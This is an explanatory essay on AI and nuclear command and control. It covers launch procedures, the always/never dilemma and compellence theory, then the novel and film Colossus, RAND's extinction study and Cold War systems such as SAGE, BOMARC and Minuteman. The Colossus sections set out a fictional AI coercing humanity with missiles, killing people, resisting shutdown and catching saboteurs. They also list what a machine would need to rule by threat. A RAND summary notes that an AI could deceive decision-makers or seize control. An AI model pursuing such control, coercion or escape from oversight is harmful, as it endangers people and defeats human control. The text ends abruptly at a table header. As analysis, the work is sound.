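# Nuclear weapons under the control of an AI: automated launch and the use of missiles to enforce compliance

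## How nuclear weapons are commanded, and what an AI could be given to do

Nuclear command and control is the system of people, sensors, computers, communications and procedures that a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons and to order or prevent their launch. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and according to the public record, people make the launch decision in all of them. Computers already do much of the work around that decision, and strategists, engineers and novelists have asked since the Cold War what would happen if a computer made it too. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) defines such an automated system as one that, once turned on, can launch nuclear weapons without further human intervention.

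Letting a machine launch nuclear weapons has two possible advantages. The machine could retaliate after an attack had killed the leaders who would have given the order. And a threat that nobody can call off may be harder to dismiss as a bluff, which matters to a state that wants to deter others or make them obey. Whether either advantage is real depends on how much of the process from warning to launch the machine controls, and on how people respond to threats.

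### From warning to launch

The American procedure is probably the best documented. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support this authority.

An order passes through five steps: detect, assess, decide, authenticate and execute. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, by the former launch officer Bruce Blair (2019), gives a timeline of these steps for a Russian missile attack. About a minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket plumes and send the data to early-warning teams in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. The teams assess the data, and by the fourth minute they must report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles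 threaten North America. They look for agreement between two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, because a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to do so in the other. However, the radars detect the missiles only between the tenth and fifteenth minutes.

If confidence is medium or high, the president is brought in between the fourth and ninth minutes. The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, takes about a minute to describe the threat, the prepared responses and the casualties each response would cause. The president then has until roughly the seventeenth minute to decide, and can choose to do nothing.

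A president who chooses to strike tells the Pentagon's command center which plan to carry out and reads out a code from a card. The code only proves that the caller is the president, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*, though many people imagine that it fires the missiles. The center turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, and the launch crews compare the codes in it with codes they keep in safes. On Blair's timeline, the missiles in silos launch between minutes 22 and 27, the first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30, and American submarines begin firing at about minute 35. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after it launches.

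A missile's flight time limits how long a president has to decide whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service gives about 30 minutes for a land-based missile from Russia and perhaps half that for one from a submarine closer to American shores. It reports estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, gives the president "at best 2-3 minutes" in one timeline, while its *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives up to twelve. Ronald Reagan wrote of six minutes. Much of the variation seems to come from where each count starts, because the lowest figure excludes the time warning teams spend ruling out a false alarm.

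In Blair's timeline, the president begins deliberating during the same minutes in which radars may or may not confirm what the satellites reported, so an order could go out on the evidence of one kind of sensor. Knight-Boyle raises the same possibility. A submarine missile with a fifteen-minute flight would land before the president in this timeline had finished deciding.

Neighboring states can have far less time than that. In the May 2025 fighting with India, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister cited in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025).

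### Firing early or waiting

Launching on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. The United States keeps this option largely because its silos cannot move, and an attack could destroy them with the missiles still inside. American officials tend to say "launch under attack" instead, meaning that several independent sensors have reported the attack. Su and colleagues find that term misleading because the missiles would still launch before any enemy warhead had exploded.

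The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survives, which strategists call a second strike. Submarines at sea are hard to find, so they make a second strike possible even if every silo is destroyed. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current US policy allows a president to "ride out" an attack in this way. Waiting gives the president time to learn whether the warning was real, but if it was, American cities or bases are hit before any reply.

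Officials have argued for decades about whether to keep the faster option. A Carter administration critique, held by the National Security Archive, granted that a president could decide within a few minutes but objected that he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) accepted that haste raises the risk of miscalculation but advised keeping the ability to fire promptly. They reasoned that a president might need it in an extreme case and that giving it up would signal to adversaries that the option was gone. They also pointed out that a president can always choose to wait.

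If a state can safely wait before deciding whether to launch, lack of time is a weak reason to give that decision to a machine. The remaining reason is the fear that an attack will leave no one alive to give the order, or no communication line to carry it.

### Always and never

Commanders want nuclear weapons that always fire on a legitimate order and never fire otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the always/never dilemma, and *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) applies it to the nuclear-armed states. The two aims conflict because any lock, code or second signature that stops a rogue officer could also block a legitimate launch, if the mechanism jams during a real attack or the person responsible for it is dead. Removing the locks and giving more people the authority to launch makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes an accident or an unauthorized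 launch more likely.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority, the legal right to order a launch, from ability, the physical means to carry it out. Most nuclear states keep authority at the top and ability much further down, divided among several people by measures such as two-person crews and unlock codes. Under predelegation, a leader gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, such as losing contact with the capital during an attack. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances.

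An automated launch system is a form of predelegation, in which a machine is given advance authority to launch nuclear weapons as well as the ability to do so. The Soviet Union partly automated retaliation with Perimeter, a system for striking back after its leaders had died, but kept a person in the launch chain.

The dilemma remains when a machine replaces the person. The machine can report an attack that is not happening (a false positive) and so break the "never", or miss a real attack (a false negative) and break the "always". Engineers can choose how strong a signal must be before the machine treats it as an attack, but with a given set of sensors, lowering that threshold produces more false positives and raising it produces more false negatives. They also have very little data for setting the threshold. No early-warning network has ever faced a real nuclear missile attack, and Su and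 colleagues describe a common concern that history contains too few nuclear crises to train an AI system on.

### How much a machine could take over

Computers can enter this process at very different depths. The table sets four degrees of automation against the five steps.

| What the machine does | Detect | Assess | Decide | Authenticate | Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects only | Machine | People | People | People | People |
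| Recommends | Machine | Machine, with people checking | People | People | People |
| Launches unless stopped | Machine | Machine | Machine, with time for a veto | Machine | Machine |
| Launches with no veto possible | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A machine used only for detection reports heat plumes and radar tracks, and people work out what they mean. A machine that makes recommendations, known as decision support, also estimates how likely an attack is and may rank the possible responses. Both keep a human in the loop, meaning nothing launches unless a person decides to launch it.

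A machine could be set to launch unless a person stops it. For example, it might announce a launch and proceed unless an officer cancels within three minutes. Specialists often describe this arrangement as a human "on" the loop. If no one can cancel the launch, the only human decisions are made before the crisis, when people write the launch rule and switch the system on.

The biggest difference in the table is between an AI that recommends a launch and one that launches unless stopped. If the officer on duty is dead, absent or confused, nothing happens under the first arrangement, but the missiles launch under the second. The meaning of authentication also changes, because today it proves that an order came from the president. With no president in the chain, it could prove only that a message came from the right computer, which would be no evidence that the decision to launch was correct.

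In practice, the line between recommending and deciding is less firm than it looks in a table, because people tend to accept what a machine reports and miss what it does not flag. This tendency is called automation bias. A president with seven minutes, one machine-made assessment and a machine-ranked list of responses legally makes the decision, but may do little more than confirm the machine's recommendation. Su and colleagues warn that operators could come to mistake a machine's suggestions for their own independent judgment.

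Specialists disagree about how dangerous it is to use AI in decision support. Jill Hruby, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considers it relatively low in risk and probably stabilizing, though in need of more research. Her strongest warning is about automated retaliatory launch. Participants at the workshop behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) placed decision support among the higher risks. They worried more about results meant to speed up a decision than about results people have time to check. They also doubted that faster analysis would necessarily give leaders more time, since it might only speed up a conflict. The workshop's caution looks better founded, at least for an attack already under way, because Blair's timeline leaves so few minutes for checking anything.

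### Threats that stop and threats that compel

States have used nuclear weapons in war only in 1945, but have threatened to use them many times. In *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 book chapter, the economist Thomas Schelling divided such threats into two kinds. Deterrence uses a threat to keep someone from starting something, while compellence, a word he introduced, uses one to make someone act or stop what they are already doing.

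He explained the difference with cars. A driver who parks across a road deters the next driver from passing. The parked driver has nothing more to do, and the second driver must choose whether to crash. If the second driver instead threatens to ram the parked car unless it moves, he must still choose whether to crash, and the parked driver can reasonably expect him to brake. To be believed, the second driver has to be going too fast to stop while leaving the parked driver enough time to move.

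A compellent threat therefore needs several things that a deterrent threat often has by default. One is a clear demand. Schelling observed that "do nothing" is easy to understand but "do something" leaves open how much, where and by when, and that without a deadline the target can put off complying forever. Another is credibility, meaning how likely the target thinks the threat is to be carried out.

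The target also needs assurance, the confidence that it will be spared if it complies, which people tend to forget. If the missiles may come anyway, the target has no reason to give in. With deterrence, assurance builds up without further action, since each day without an attack confirms that states that don't cross the line are not harmed. A state that gives in to a compellent threat has no such record to rely on, and it may expect another demand to follow. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, makes the related point that coercion requires the enemy's cooperation, an idea that many military professionals dislike.

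Finally, the side making the threat needs a way to see whether the target has complied. This is easy if the demand is to withdraw ships, but hard if it is to end secret support for rebels or to behave well for years. Schelling noted that demands like these, which take longer to meet, call for pledges, hostages, or a threat that can be renewed.

A system built to deter a nuclear attack watches for missiles or explosions, which are rare and physically distinctive, but one built to enforce a demand would have to tell obedience from disobedience, even when the obedience was late, partial or faked. If it mistook obedience for disobedience, it would punish people who had complied.

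Scholars dispute whether nuclear threats can compel anyone, even when humans control the weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz describe skeptics, including Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who think nuclear weapons have little use beyond self-defense because offensive nuclear threats are hard to believe. Others, such as Matthew Kroenig, think states can make such threats believable. Both camps can accept that compelling is harder than deterring, partly because a government that gives in to a demand does so publicly.

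### The game of chicken

A nuclear threat is hardest to make credible when the target could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons, because carrying out the threat would amount to suicide. One answer is to claim that nobody will have a choice. In 1959, during an argument over Berlin, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman, "Our rockets will fly automatically." Schelling, who retold the story, doubted that a responsible government could rely on such displays, because adversaries would expect it to reconsider at the last moment and find a way to offer one more chance.

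Strategists study this problem through the game of chicken. Two drivers race toward each other, and whoever swerves is humiliated. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 1 point and the other gains 1. If both swerve, nothing changes, and if they crash, each loses 100. Each driver does best to swerve if the other won't, and to stay on course if the other will. So each tries to look committed to staying on course. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the opponent to choose between losing 1 and losing 100.

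A country that automates its nuclear launch is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel to show that he can't swerve. This works only if the other side sees the commitment, believes it, and can still back down. If both sides have automated their launches, neither can back down to avoid war.

Governments have mostly preferred brinkmanship, which is less final. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes Schelling's description of it as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war," a risk that the state creating it does not fully control. He compared it to two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can edge toward the drop until the other is frightened enough to give in. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as brinkmanship,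 using a game of chicken that unfolds over time.

A little arithmetic shows why a small risk can be enough, and where assurance comes in. Let *c* be what the target loses by complying and *D* what it loses in a nuclear war. Let *p* be the chance of war if it refuses, and *r* the chance of war even if it complies. Refusing then costs *pD* on average, and complying costs *c* + *rD*. The target does better by complying when

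(*p* − *r*) × *D* > *c*.

With *c* at 1 and *D* at 100, as in the car game, a 3 percent risk of war is enough to make compliance worthwhile if complying removes the risk entirely. If complying still leaves a 2.5 percent risk, the target is better off refusing. A launch system prone to false alarms raises *p* and *r* by about the same amount, so it makes war more likely without giving the target any more reason to obey.

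## Colossus: a fictional defence computer that rules by missile threat

In *Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer and former naval officer D. F. Jones, a computer uses nuclear missiles to make the whole world obey it. Joseph Sargent directed the 1970 film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. In both, the American government gives the computer full control of its nuclear weapons to prevent war. The computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and prevents war by using the two countries' missiles to threaten them both, and then everyone else. The story describes the steps of coercion in enough detail to show what a real machine would need, though it can't prove that such a plan would work.

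### Handing over the arsenal

The novel takes place in the 1990s, after the United States and Canada have merged. The president is eager to hand the launch decision to Colossus, but Charles Forbin, the scientist who led the project, has doubts. In the film, Forbin is as proud of the machine as the president is.

In the novel, the government expects a computer to take in more information than any person could, act on it faster, and never panic or lose its temper. According to SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones*, the government also hopes to spend less on the army and more on the country's welfare. Probe/Search, a fan blog, quotes a speech in which the president borrows the philosopher Bertrand Russell's argument that a man can be expected to walk a tightrope safely for ten minutes, but not for two hundred years.

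Russell argues that small risks add up. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war is 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for 200 years is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. But the risk also adds up when a machine controls the weapons. Handing over control helps only if the machine makes fewer fatal mistakes per year than people do, which is very hard to know before switching it on.

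In the film's announcement, transcribed in Sci-Fi Film Fiesta (2020), the president tells the world that a machine took over the defense of the free world at three that morning. Colossus decides from the intelligence it receives whether an attack "is about to be launched," then selects and fires whatever weapons it considers appropriate. Nobody can veto a launch. Colossus may fire before the enemy has launched anything, which goes further than launch on warning. The president promises that it "cannot act at all so long as there is no threat," but Colossus alone decides what counts as a threat.

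The computer sits inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor, and the film surrounds it with a radioactive moat. Kirkus Reviews quotes the novel's claim that "no human being can touch Colossus." Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, an analysis of the film's technology, accepts most of the plot but finds it hard to believe that the computer has no off switch. According to SFFWorld, the novel explains that safeguards would make the machine vulnerable.

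That explanation is plausible because it follows from the always/never dilemma. If the president had a switch to stop Colossus, a spy or an enemy who had captured the president could use it too. The AI researcher David Pynadath, in *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), compares Colossus with HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL came from a space program, and an astronaut could shut down its higher functions. The designers of Colossus, a military system, worried about hostile people, so they made it impenetrable to everyone, including themselves.

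### The first demand

Soon after it starts up, Colossus reports that another system like it exists. The Soviet Union has built a defense computer called Guardian. Colossus asks for a link to it, and both governments agree. The two computers begin with simple arithmetic, move on to calculus, and are soon using a language that no human can follow. The American and Soviet leaders fear for their military secrets and cut the link.

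The computers demand that the link between them be restored. In the novel, Colossus writes, "RESTORE COMMUNICATIONS FORTHWITH." In the film, the president refuses, and Colossus replies only, "Action will be taken." Jovial Jay's *Colossus*, a review of the film, notes that the scientists think Colossus is bluffing. Colossus then fires a missile at a Siberian oil complex, and Guardian fires one at an air force base in Texas. Each computer could shoot down the other's missile, but Young's notes on the film explain that both refuse until the link is restored.

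The leaders give in. Colossus intercepts the missile heading for Texas, but the other one hits the oil complex and destroys a nearby town. Soviet officials blame a meteorite and say that as many as 6,000 people may have died, while the American president tells the public that a test missile malfunctioned. In the novel, an interceptor meets the missile over Siberia, but the Soviets have been slow to reconnect and a town is still destroyed.

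### From surveillance to world control

In the film, Forbin flies to Rome to meet Kuprin, the scientist who designed Guardian. The computers find out and order Forbin home. They also order Soviet agents to kill Kuprin, and threaten to destroy Moscow if the agents refuse. The agents shoot him. Colossus later tells Forbin that Kuprin was redundant because Forbin was available, according to the film blog Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek (2024).

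Colossus then puts Forbin under constant surveillance. To get some privacy, he claims that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress. Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires with her, objects that his first answer is what he wants rather than what he requires, and allows him four. Forbin and Markham use the time to plan with the rest of his team.

The American and Soviet governments can't break into the computer, so they plan to disable its missiles by replacing the warheads' triggers with dummies during routine servicing. Replacing them all will take three years. Then Colossus orders the missiles aimed at countries it does not yet control. It can launch missiles but can't aim them, so technicians have to work on every one, which lets the plotters replace the triggers much faster. Meanwhile, programmers try to overload the computer with a doctored test program. Colossus notices,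 has guards execute the men responsible, and orders the bodies left in view for 24 hours.

Colossus has also been watching the crews work on the triggers, and lets them continue until it has a worldwide audience. During a broadcast to every country, it detonates two warheads in their silos, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, killing the crews there.

The novel's plotters communicate only by courier, while the film's officials discuss the plan in a room full of telephones that Colossus can tap. Colossus still catches the novel's plotters, and its punishment is worse than in the film: it vaporizes Los Angeles (Dellinger, 2019, *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones*). According to Probe/Search, it also fires a Soviet missile at the sabotaged American silo because it can no longer launch or detonate the warhead there, though summaries of the novel differ on this point.

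In the film's broadcast, Colossus, now merged with Guardian, calls itself the voice of World Control. TCM's *The Forbin Project* quotes it as saying, "Obey me and live or disobey me and die." It will not permit war, and it promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease. It says people will lose their freedom, which it calls an illusion, but will come to defend Colossus out of self-interest. It orders all 500,000 inhabitants of Crete (the Isle of Wight in the novel) to leave so that Forbin can build a larger computer there. When Colossus says that Forbin will come to love it, he answers "Never!", while the novel ends with a less certain "Never?"

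### The episodes as compellence

The table sets out the film's main episodes in the terms that Schelling used for compellence.

| Demand | Deadline | Threat | Assurance | How Colossus checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the link | None at first, then the missiles' flight time | Two missiles already in the air | The computers will try to intercept them once the link is back | The link works or it doesn't |
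| Kill Kuprin | Immediate | The destruction of Moscow | Moscow will be spared | Probably by monitoring communications |
| Keep Forbin under surveillance | Immediate | More launches | None, though Forbin wins some privacy | Cameras and microphones |
| Re-aim the missiles without interfering with them | None stated | More launches, though it punishes with executions and explosions in the silos | None stated | Cameras in the silos |
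| Accept Colossus's rule | Immediate and permanent | Death | Peace and an end to famine and disease | Sensors and monitored communications worldwide |

Colossus's first demand is close to ideal for compellence. It requires one specific action that people can take quickly, and Colossus can tell at once whether they have taken it. The missile's flight time sets the deadline, which Probe/Search gives as 607 seconds in the film.

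By launching first and then offering to intercept the missile, Colossus also avoids a problem in Schelling's car example, where the threatening driver can't stop if the other driver is slow to move. Nobody can dismiss the threat as a bluff after the launch, but Colossus can still spare the target. A real state would struggle to copy this because it would have to rely on missile defense to save a city.

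Even this demand goes wrong. As Sci-fi Interfaces points out, the Soviets say they were trying to reconnect and ran out of time, so the town's people die because engineers were slow, not because anyone was defiant. This raises *r*, the risk of being hit despite complying, in the inequality at the end of the last section, and so weakens the reason to comply. Restoring the link also requires both governments to act, so either could do everything asked of it and still fail because of the other.

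The later demands are harder to check. Colossus requires technicians to service the missiles without sabotaging them, but sabotage looks much like honest repair from a distance, so it has to watch the work inside the silos. The final demand, to accept its rule, never ends. Schelling thought demands like that needed a renewable threat. Colossus can renew its threat because it can punish one town or one crew at a time and still have thousands of weapons left.

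### What a machine would need

A machine that set out to rule in this way would need at least six things.

1. It would need control of launch, meaning that it could fire or detonate some weapons without anyone's help. The people it threatened would have to know this.
2. It would need sensors that could tell whether people had really obeyed.
3. It would need protection from shutdown. That includes its power supply, its sensors and its connections to the missiles, as well as the computer itself.
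4. It would need limited punishments, because killing everyone leaves nobody to obey.
5. It would need people or robots to maintain the missiles and to do anything else that requires hands.
6. It would need some way to convince people that obedience would keep them safe.

Pynadath jokes that with weapons like these, Colossus hardly needed its intelligence and could have followed one simple rule, "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." The rule covers the first item on the list but omits some of the hardest. The machine would still have to find out whether X had given it Y, and X would have to believe that giving it Y would prevent an attack.

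Colossus's builders gave it the first and third items because a computer meant to deter an attack needs them too. They also gave it 100,000 remote sensors and communication devices. It got cameras in the silos only later, by threatening people. A computer built for deterrence may therefore start with some of what it needs to coerce people and use that to get the rest.

### A machine that doesn't fear retaliation

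Colossus has no cities or citizens to lose, unlike a government that threatens a nuclear-armed rival. According to Musings of a Middle-Aged Geek, the Soviet leader in the film doesn't retaliate for the destroyed town because he knows that no human chose to attack it. Striking American cities would only have killed more of the machines' victims.

One way to judge a threat is to ask whether the side making it would be better off carrying it out than backing down. Let *g* be what it gains in future obedience by punishing someone, and *k* what the punishment costs it. The threat is believable if

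*g* > *k*.

For a government facing a nuclear-armed rival, *k* can include the loss of its own capital. Colossus loses a missile and some useful workers when it destroys one oil town, and two superpowers then start to obey it. On this test, a machine that doesn't fear retaliation does make more credible threats.

The advantage shrinks as the punishment grows. Bombing a large city destroys more of the workforce and industry that Colossus needs, so *k* rises. If Colossus kills everyone, *g* falls to zero because nobody is left to obey. While it needs people, Colossus can credibly threaten a town or a city but not the whole human race. "Disobey and die" works best against a few people at a time, and Colossus mostly uses it that way. For example, it has Kuprin shot and the programmers executed without firing a missile.

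The scientists who had built Colossus knew that it had no cities to lose, but they still took its first threat for a bluff because they had never seen it act against them. After the missile strike on Siberia, a threat against Moscow was enough to get Kuprin killed. The story suggests that a record of carrying out threats matters more than automation. Experiments in Britain have since tested how people respond to automated nuclear threats.

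### Why anyone would trust it

Colossus keeps some of its promises. It shoots down the missile heading for Texas once the link is restored, and it turns off the bedroom camera when it has agreed to. It doesn't punish people out of anger, and it benefits from keeping its workers alive. A person deciding whether to obey might reasonably find its promises more reassuring than a human dictator's.

But each concession brings a new demand. After people restore the link, Colossus demands that Kuprin be killed, then that Forbin be watched, that the missiles be aimed at other countries, and finally that Crete be emptied. Schelling said a target of compellence would fear this kind of escalation. Colossus also lets the sabotage continue so that it can make an example of the saboteurs, so people can no longer assume they are safe when it is silent.

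Kuprin's death is the strongest reason to doubt that being useful to Colossus will keep people safe. Colossus had him killed because it no longer needed him, and it is now ordering Forbin to build more advanced machines. If the machines people build for it can do the technicians' work, Colossus will no longer need the technicians either.

People might obey anyway, because refusing looks much worse. Suppose that refusing brings a 90 percent chance of destruction, obeying still leaves a 50 percent chance, and the target counts destruction as a loss of 100. Obeying then reduces the expected loss by 40, so it is the better choice unless the target values what it gives up at more than 40. A frightening enough threat can therefore make up for poor assurance if the demand is small. Giving up freedom permanently is a large demand, and people like Forbin might value their freedom at more than 40.

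### Whether its maintainers could stop it

Throughout the story, Colossus depends on people to service and aim its missiles, install its cameras and shoot its enemies. An obvious objection is that the people who maintain such a machine could stop working, or do the work badly, until its weapons failed.

But neglect might take years to disarm Colossus, which can destroy a city today. Colossus can kill and replace a technician who refuses alone. A mass refusal would be much more dangerous to it, since it can't execute its whole workforce and keep its missiles working. But people would have to organize the refusal while Colossus listened to their communications, which is why Forbin's few unmonitored nights matter so much.

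Secret sabotage avoids an open confrontation, but it does no good until the saboteurs have disabled nearly every weapon. Sci-fi Interfaces puts the American arsenal at 31,255 weapons at its peak, two years before the film was made. Disabling 99 percent of them would leave more than 300, enough to threaten every large city on Earth. The saboteurs would also have to go unnoticed each time. If each trigger replacement carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery, they would have about a 37 percent chance of replacing 1,000 triggers undetected, and almost no chance of replacing 30,000.

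So the objection is weak in the short run and much stronger over years, unless the machine gets robots that can maintain it. Jones seems to have seen this. In the 1974 sequel, *The Fall of Colossus*, the computer has ruled for five years when Forbin, Markham and their colleague Blake destroy its memory. They get the method from Martians, but it works because Colossus still accepts information from people.

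### Could an AI take over real arsenals?

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization that helped develop Cold War nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

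The team did not find a way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the 12,000-plus warheads in the nine nuclear arsenals, some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland. The team took engineered pathogens and powerful greenhouse gases more seriously as extinction threats.

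The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* summarizes three ways the RAND report imagined AI could lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could deliberately put AI into the decision chain. An AI could deceive decision-makers with political disinformation or false technical data. Or it could take control without permission, most likely through computer networks and in a future where nuclear safeguards had weakened.

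RAND's conclusion about extinction has little bearing on coercion, because a machine needs only a few usable missiles to force people to obey, and it has to leave them alive. The RAND team thought that an AI would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. A machine like Colossus could rule by threat without that goal, and it could rely on human maintainers for as long as they obeyed.

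Gaining control of physical systems would still be a serious obstacle. An intruder in the computer network would have to get past or replace the crews who share the ability to launch. Deceiving a president might cause one launch, but a machine enforcing demands would have to be able to punish people whenever it chose and hold back when they complied.

The remaining route is the one in the novel, in which a government willingly hands over the weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. If governments keep to it, a machine could not gain Colossus's powers in this way. The consensus would protect less against deception, since a deceived president is still a human making the decision. Science advisers to the Nuclear Threat Initiative similarly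 fear that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary for nuclear security but not sufficient (NTI, 2025).

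## SAGE, BOMARC and Minuteman: Cold War computers and American nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had computers that could steer nuclear air-defense missiles toward Soviet bombers, though people still had to launch the missiles. The country never gave a computer the powers of Colossus. For the long-range missiles aimed at the Soviet Union, the Air Force relied on pairs of officers in underground bunkers, who checked each order and turned keys. Commanders trusted machines much more with air defense than with attacks on another country.

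### How SAGE tracked bombers

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was a network of radars and computers for defending North America against Soviet bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the Air Force. The first center opened in 1958. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* describes a network of 23 sites across the United States and Canada that became fully operational in 1963.

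Radar stations converted their readings into digital data and sent them over telephone lines to a direction center, where a computer combined them into one picture of the sky. Each operator watched part of that picture on a screen. Operators could ask the computer for information about an object, or assign it an identification number by pointing a light gun at it. Before SAGE, people had done jobs such as observing, plotting and assigning targets to weapons by hand, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

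Descriptions of SAGE differ on how much the computer decided. *SAGE Defense Operation* (1956), a Popular Electronics article published before the first center opened, says the computer evaluated the radar data, worked out the best use of the defenses, and directed the weapons until they brought the attacker down. Thelen, in *IBM SAGE*, describes a computer that presented data to operators "for human decisions," and Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, also describes computers that assisted people. Thelen and Volmar seem closer to the truth about the decision to fire, because a senior officer had to operate a switch before a nuclear missile could leave its shelter. The magazine was mostly right that the computer directed the missile after launch.

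### BOMARC, a nuclear missile steered by computer

BOMARC was a missile for shooting down bombers. Air Force Magazine (2012) reports that it had a range of up to 400 miles and carried a nuclear warhead about half as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. With a warhead that size, the missile didn't need to hit a bomber to destroy it.

*BOMARC and Nuclear Armament 1951-1963*, a history Ray wrote inside the Air Force's Air Defense Command, describes how the missile worked. Each BOMARC lay flat in a concrete shelter with its warhead attached. At launch the roof opened and a mechanism raised the missile upright. The older model could take off within two minutes and the newer one within 30 seconds. The SAGE computer then sent steering signals for most of the flight, until the missile's own radar took over near the target. The missile armed its warhead only in this last phase, and a fuze detonated it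 when the target came close enough.

| Step | What the machines did | What people had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Find aircraft | Radars and the SAGE computer tracked them | Watch the screens |
| Identify them | The computer supplied data on each track | Query and label the tracks |
| Choose a weapon | The computer matched weapons to targets | Decide whether to use it |
| Launch | The shelter opened and the launcher raised the missile | Act at both the SAGE center and the missile site |
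| Fly to the target | SAGE steered the missile, then its own radar did | Nothing |
| Explode | The missile armed and fired the warhead | Nothing |

BOMARC therefore did not launch automatically, since it stayed in its shelter until people acted. After launch, it could find its target and explode without another human decision. People made more of the decisions when SAGE guided crewed fighters. According to a history republished by Pocket, the autopilot followed directions from the ground until the bomber was within range of the fighter's radar. The pilot then took control, chose a weapon and fired it. Unlike BOMARC, a fighter had someone aboard who might notice that the supposed bomber was an airliner.

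The Air Force was very worried about accidents. Ray lists equipment failure, human error, and deliberate sabotage by someone disloyal or mentally ill as possible causes. He notes that human error had traditionally caused more than half of accidents. Under the two-person rule, anyone working on a warhead had to have a second person present who understood the task. Inspectors failed five squadrons between 1961 and 1963 for faults such as broken intruder alarms and uncertified staff handling warheads, but all five later passed.

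The safety rules for the older BOMARC required people at two places to cooperate in a launch. At the SAGE center, only two senior officers had access to the switch. But in January 1962, an Air Force safety survey found that one person who knew the newer model well might be able to launch it alone. The Air Force assigned two people to the vulnerable equipment while it looked for a permanent solution. In July 1963 it adopted a simple physical change that required someone at the missile site to act before a launch.

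For a year and a half, the equipment had allowed something the Air Force was trying to rule out. A government can promise to keep people in the loop and still build equipment that works without them. Inspectors found the mistake in BOMARC by looking for ways the equipment might fail, not by reading the rules.

Volmar counts nearly two dozen military command systems that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE. But by the time SAGE was complete, the main danger came from ballistic missiles, which it couldn't stop. *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a manual for a backup to SAGE, warns that the direction centers might be among the first targets of a missile attack. Many of them also stood near bomber bases that the Soviet Union would probably attack anyway, so a computer in one of these centers would have been a poor choice for ordering retaliation after the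 people who could order it had been killed.

### Launching a Minuteman

The Minuteman is a land-based missile that can reach another continent in about half an hour. The first went on alert during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and by the end of 1967 the United States had 1,000 of them, according to the National Park Service's *Backbone of the US Nuclear Arsenal*. Computers and satellites could warn of an attack, but the Air Force assigned the last steps before launch to people.

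Two officers sat in each launch control center, deep underground. The National Park Service's *Missileers* says that nobody could enter the room alone, and that each officer put a personal padlock on the box holding the launch keys. When an order arrived, both officers had to agree that its codes were authentic before they unlocked the box. They then prepared the missiles and turned their keys at the same moment. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* says the two key switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The procedure took less than five minutes.

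Even then, the missiles wouldn't launch until a second "vote" arrived from another launch center or from an airborne command post. The second vote stops one crew from launching on its own, but several centers can also outvote one that tries to block an authorized launch. Airmen Wiese interviewed for *The myth of the big red button* call the "always" side of the always/never dilemma "positive control" and the "never" side "nuclear surety."

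Some arithmetic shows why the Air Force might want to require launch votes from two crews rather than from one or from all. Suppose five crews share control of the same missiles. Each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to launch without an order, and a 10 percent chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling when a real order comes. The chances would then be roughly as follows.

| Crews that must agree | Chance of an unauthorized launch | Chance that a real order fails |
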